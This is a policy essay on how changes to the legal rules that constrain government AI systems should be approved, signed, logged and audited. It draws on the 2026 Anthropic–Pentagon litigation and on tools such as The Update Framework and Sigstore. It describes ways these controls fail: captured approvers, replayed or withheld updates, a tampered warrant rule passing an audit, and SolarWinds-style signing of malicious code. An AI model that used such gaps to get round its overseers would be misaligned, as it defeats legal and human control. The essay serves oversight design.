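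The specification should have a protected core that this procedure cannot change. The software would reject any ordinary update to the core, and changing it might require four approvers, a longer wait and an act of the legislature.

Emergency changes need an automatic expiry date. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 has a similar mechanism for interception warrants. A minister normally needs a judge's approval before a warrant takes effect. In urgent cases the minister can issue one alone, but a judge must decide by the third working day afterwards whether to approve it, and the warrant ends if the judge refuses.

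An expiry date is a weak check on a change if the person who made the change can also renew it. President Bush's secret surveillance authorization of 2001 expired about every 45 days, and he kept renewing it for years. A different body, preferably the legislature, should decide on renewal.

### Where the distinction breaks down

Suppose a ministry proposes that an AI system scan all citizens' messages for threats against judges. The change would protect judges, as the ministry may point out, but it would also permit the system to read messages it previously had to leave alone, so it should take the slow route. Approvers should split a mixed update into its separate effects and treat the whole update as loosening if any part permits something new.

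That test doesn't catch every case. A rule that forbids a planning assistant to suggest air strikes within 500 metres of a hospital counts as tightening, because it only forbids, and it makes the patients safer. But if an enemy mortar crew beside the hospital is shelling a village, the army loses one way of stopping the crew, and the villagers are worse off.

Almost any limit on a state's power might leave someone less well protected. If every change with that risk had to take the slow route, the fast one would hardly ever be used. A better solution is to let the hospital rule take effect at once but expire after two weeks unless three approvers confirm it. That gives a military lawyer time to work out how the rule affects the village.

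An urgent update that loosens restrictions in wartime is harder to accommodate. Suppose an enemy attacks and the legislature authorizes strikes on its territory the same day. The planning assistant would still refuse to help because its specification doesn't include that authority. Making the army wait 30 days would defeat a lawful decision by elected representatives and might lead to deaths.

Three approvers should be able to load this change within an hour over a secure line. They would have to cite the legislature's act, limit the permission to the enemy named in the act, and leave the core unchanged. The change would expire after two weeks unless the legislature renewed it. Approvers can do much of the work in peacetime by drafting and testing wartime rules that stay switched off until a defined event occurs.

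Someone planning to seize power would also choose this route. A president could invent an attack and call the approvers at night. Requiring a public act of the legislature makes this harder, but a government under sudden attack may have to respond before its legislature can meet. For those first hours, the specification can permit defence against the attacking forces without permitting any action against the country's own population.

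### Three approvals out of five

Suppose there are five approvers, each with a 10% chance of being under the control of someone who wants a bad update. If any one of them can approve it alone, the chance that it goes through is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If three must sign, the chance is the sum of the chances that exactly three, exactly four or all five are captured:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

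Requiring all five approvers would cut the risk of captured approvers passing an illegitimate update to 0.001%, but any one captured approver could then block a legitimate update, and the chance of having at least one is again 41%. With three of five, both risks are 0.9%, because blocking an update also takes three people. That balance is the main reason to prefer three to a higher number.

The result depends on the five being independent of one another. If one superior appoints all of them, can dismiss them and gets whatever he wants from them, five signatures offer no more protection than one. If that superior has a 10% chance of being captured, a bad update has a 10% chance of going through, nearly twelve times the earlier figure.

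Changing who appoints whom restores much of the protection. If the superior controls three approvers, the risk stays at 10%, because three are enough. If he controls two, he still needs one of the other three, and the total risk falls to about 2.8%. Therefore, no one should be able to appoint or dismiss more than two approvers.

Who can dismiss the lawyers who approve an update matters as much as who appoints them. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. A president can usually replace both the ministry lawyers and the military lawyers in a government, so they may not be two separate checks.

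The 10% is an assumption, since nobody has measured how often approvers of this kind give in. Honest approvers can also make the same mistake, particularly if all five rely on one summary by a junior lawyer. At least two of them should read the act itself before seeing anyone else's conclusion.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and private vetoes

A 2026 lawsuit concerned whether a company should have one of these votes. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" instead. When the company refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems.

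The government objected to a private company limiting what an elected government may lawfully do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, testified that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that commanders face uncertainty when a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful uses.

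Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes operational decisions. He said the two exceptions covered "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The company considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and thought existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

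These two reasons deserve different weight. A developer knows more than anyone else about how its model fails, so its judgment on autonomous weapons is the kind an approver should provide. Whether surveillance law is too weak is a political question, and a company has no better claim to decide it than other citizens, though it may decline to sell. The government's argument is strong against a company that wants a say during an operation, but much weaker as a case for "all lawful uses", because that term leaves the department to interpret the limits on its own conduct.

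The two courts also described Anthropic's control over updates differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, that it could not alter or shut down a model once the department was running it, and that its usage limits were purely contractual. Any update had to be a complete replacement of the old model, and cloud providers and the department tested each new version before approving it. On this account, the department already had final approval over every release.

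The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department can't keep using systems "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. Both accounts can be right, because Anthropic couldn't change the running model but would train the next one. The department could reject the new version only by staying with an ageing system or changing supplier.

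The courts reached opposite results because they applied different statutes. On 27 August Judge Lin set aside one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The statute behind that designation covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law, which covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product.

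The D.C. Circuit majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Henderson, dissenting, would have limited manipulation to deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that openly enforces restrictions it dislikes. In the National Law Review's view, the majority's reasoning could reach any developer able to push an update.

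That ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own work but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expected the court to grant it, because the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

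While the ruling stands, a developer that withholds its approval could lose all its Pentagon business. On a panel of five that includes a ministry lawyer and a military lawyer, the executive would then influence three votes, enough to pass an update. Congress could protect the developer's vote by statute but limit it to certifying that a release behaves as described, so that the developer could not block an update because it disliked the law.

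### Signed updates and public logs

A rule that three people must approve an update is of little use if an engineer can install it without their approval. Digital signatures let each copy of the system check the approvals. An approver signs the update file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature. Changing even one letter of the file after signing makes the signature invalid.

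The Update Framework, a free design for distributing software safely, builds on this. Each device holds a list of trusted public keys and a threshold, such as three of five, and rejects any update with too few valid signatures. Different folders can have different keys and thresholds, so the protected core could require four signatures and ordinary entries three. Replacing the list of approvers requires enough signatures from both the old and new approvers, so a superior who fired all five would still need three of their keys to replace them.

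The framework also addresses two less obvious attacks. Someone might deliver last year's specification, which has genuine signatures but lacks the new warrant rule. Each release therefore has a version number, and devices reject any number lower than the one they already have. Someone might instead withhold updates altogether. The framework therefore uses a small, short-lived signed file that identifies the latest release. A device that stops receiving new copies of this file can detect the problem when its last copy expires. For a laptop at a remote post, the operator would have to make the file last longer than the gap between supply flights.

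Cryptographers also use "threshold signature" for a method in which each approver holds a share of one key and any three can jointly produce a single signature. In common versions, that signature doesn't reveal which three took part. Separate signatures suit legal rules better because an investigator will want to know who approved an update.

Sigstore, another free project, adds a log of signatures that anyone can read. An approver logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links their identity to a temporary key. They then sign the file with that key.

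The log combines the fingerprints of its entries in pairs, then does the same with the results until one fingerprint represents the whole log. Altering an old entry would change that final fingerprint. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 intermediate fingerprints, so even a small device can check the proof. An approver who watches the log can also find signatures that somebody else made in their name, although only after the fact.

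Together these tools prove which keys approved which file and roughly when, but not that a key's owner was the one who used it or was free to refuse. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the software company SolarWinds added malicious code to an update before the company signed it. The signature was therefore genuine, and as many as 18,000 customers installed the update.

A signature does not prove that anyone read the law correctly. If John Yoo had signed his 2001 surveillance opinion with a secret key, the signature would have been valid even if the opinion misread the law. Each entry in the log should therefore point to the lawyer's written reasons.

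### When the rules are secret

An agency can't publish a classified rule for 30 days of objections, but it can publish the rule's fingerprint (a cryptographic hash). If a court or committee later obtains the text, it can use the fingerprint to confirm that the text hasn't changed since the approvers signed it. The agency should add a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint, so that an outsider can't discover the text by computing fingerprints of likely wordings until one matches.

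A fingerprint lets outsiders check the text later, but they can't object to a rule they can't read. The agency therefore needs reviewers from outside the agency who have security clearances. Legislative committees are the usual choice, and how much they can do depends on what they receive. In 2003, after a secret briefing on Bush's surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he could not evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and was not allowed to consult his staff.

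Notices can also leave out important information. The statute in the California case requires the defense secretary to find that no milder measure is reasonably available and to explain to congressional committees the basis for the decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Hegseth's letters in March 2026 did not describe which milder measures he had considered. A committee reviewing an AI legal specification should get the old and new text, the legal opinion, any dissent and the test results, and its cleared staff should be able to read all of them.

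Auditors with security clearances can do work that legislators don't have time for, such as comparing the installed rules with the approved ones every month. Their independence depends on who can dismiss them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews US counter-terrorism surveillance and has access to classified programmes. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of its members, leaving it without the quorum it needs to open new investigations. An auditor of secret rules should serve a fixed term and report to the legislature as well as to the agency.

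For the most sensitive changes, a cleared lawyer could argue against the update before a judge. The surveillance court has had a similar option since 2015, when it gained the power to appoint outside advisers. This review takes time, so an urgent change would have to take effect under the emergency procedure and expire if the judge rejected it.

### What the audits of 2026 cover

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that might seem to provide an outside approver. It has four layers of control: monitoring inside the company, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

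The monitoring covers the "capabilities and alignment" of models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and is meant to stop them from hacking other systems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four layers, and none of the quoted text mentions a model's legal rules or who may change them. A company could count legal compliance as part of alignment, but the auditor would still be checking whether the controls are "operating as intended", and a model that followed a tampered warrant rule might pass.

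The accord also doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories are to develop standards together. A federal task force announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026), so the government could still raise the question of legal updates.

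In September, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Such an evaluator might see a developer training new legal limits into a model. The evaluator would not see a prompt or a dated library that an intelligence agency edits on its own classified network, just as Anthropic could not see the department's prompts.

State measures such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's registry of AI auditors face a different obstacle, because a state can't order a federal agency to open a classified specification, whatever it requires of developers. A registry can help a customer find a qualified auditor, but the customer still has to define the auditor's job.

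An agency that wants an audit of its legal updates should therefore require one in its contracts. The auditor would pick dates at random, retrieve the rules the system was using on those dates, and compare them with the signed entries and the law then in force. To find withheld updates, the auditor would also pick recent amendments from the statute book and check when each one reached the system.
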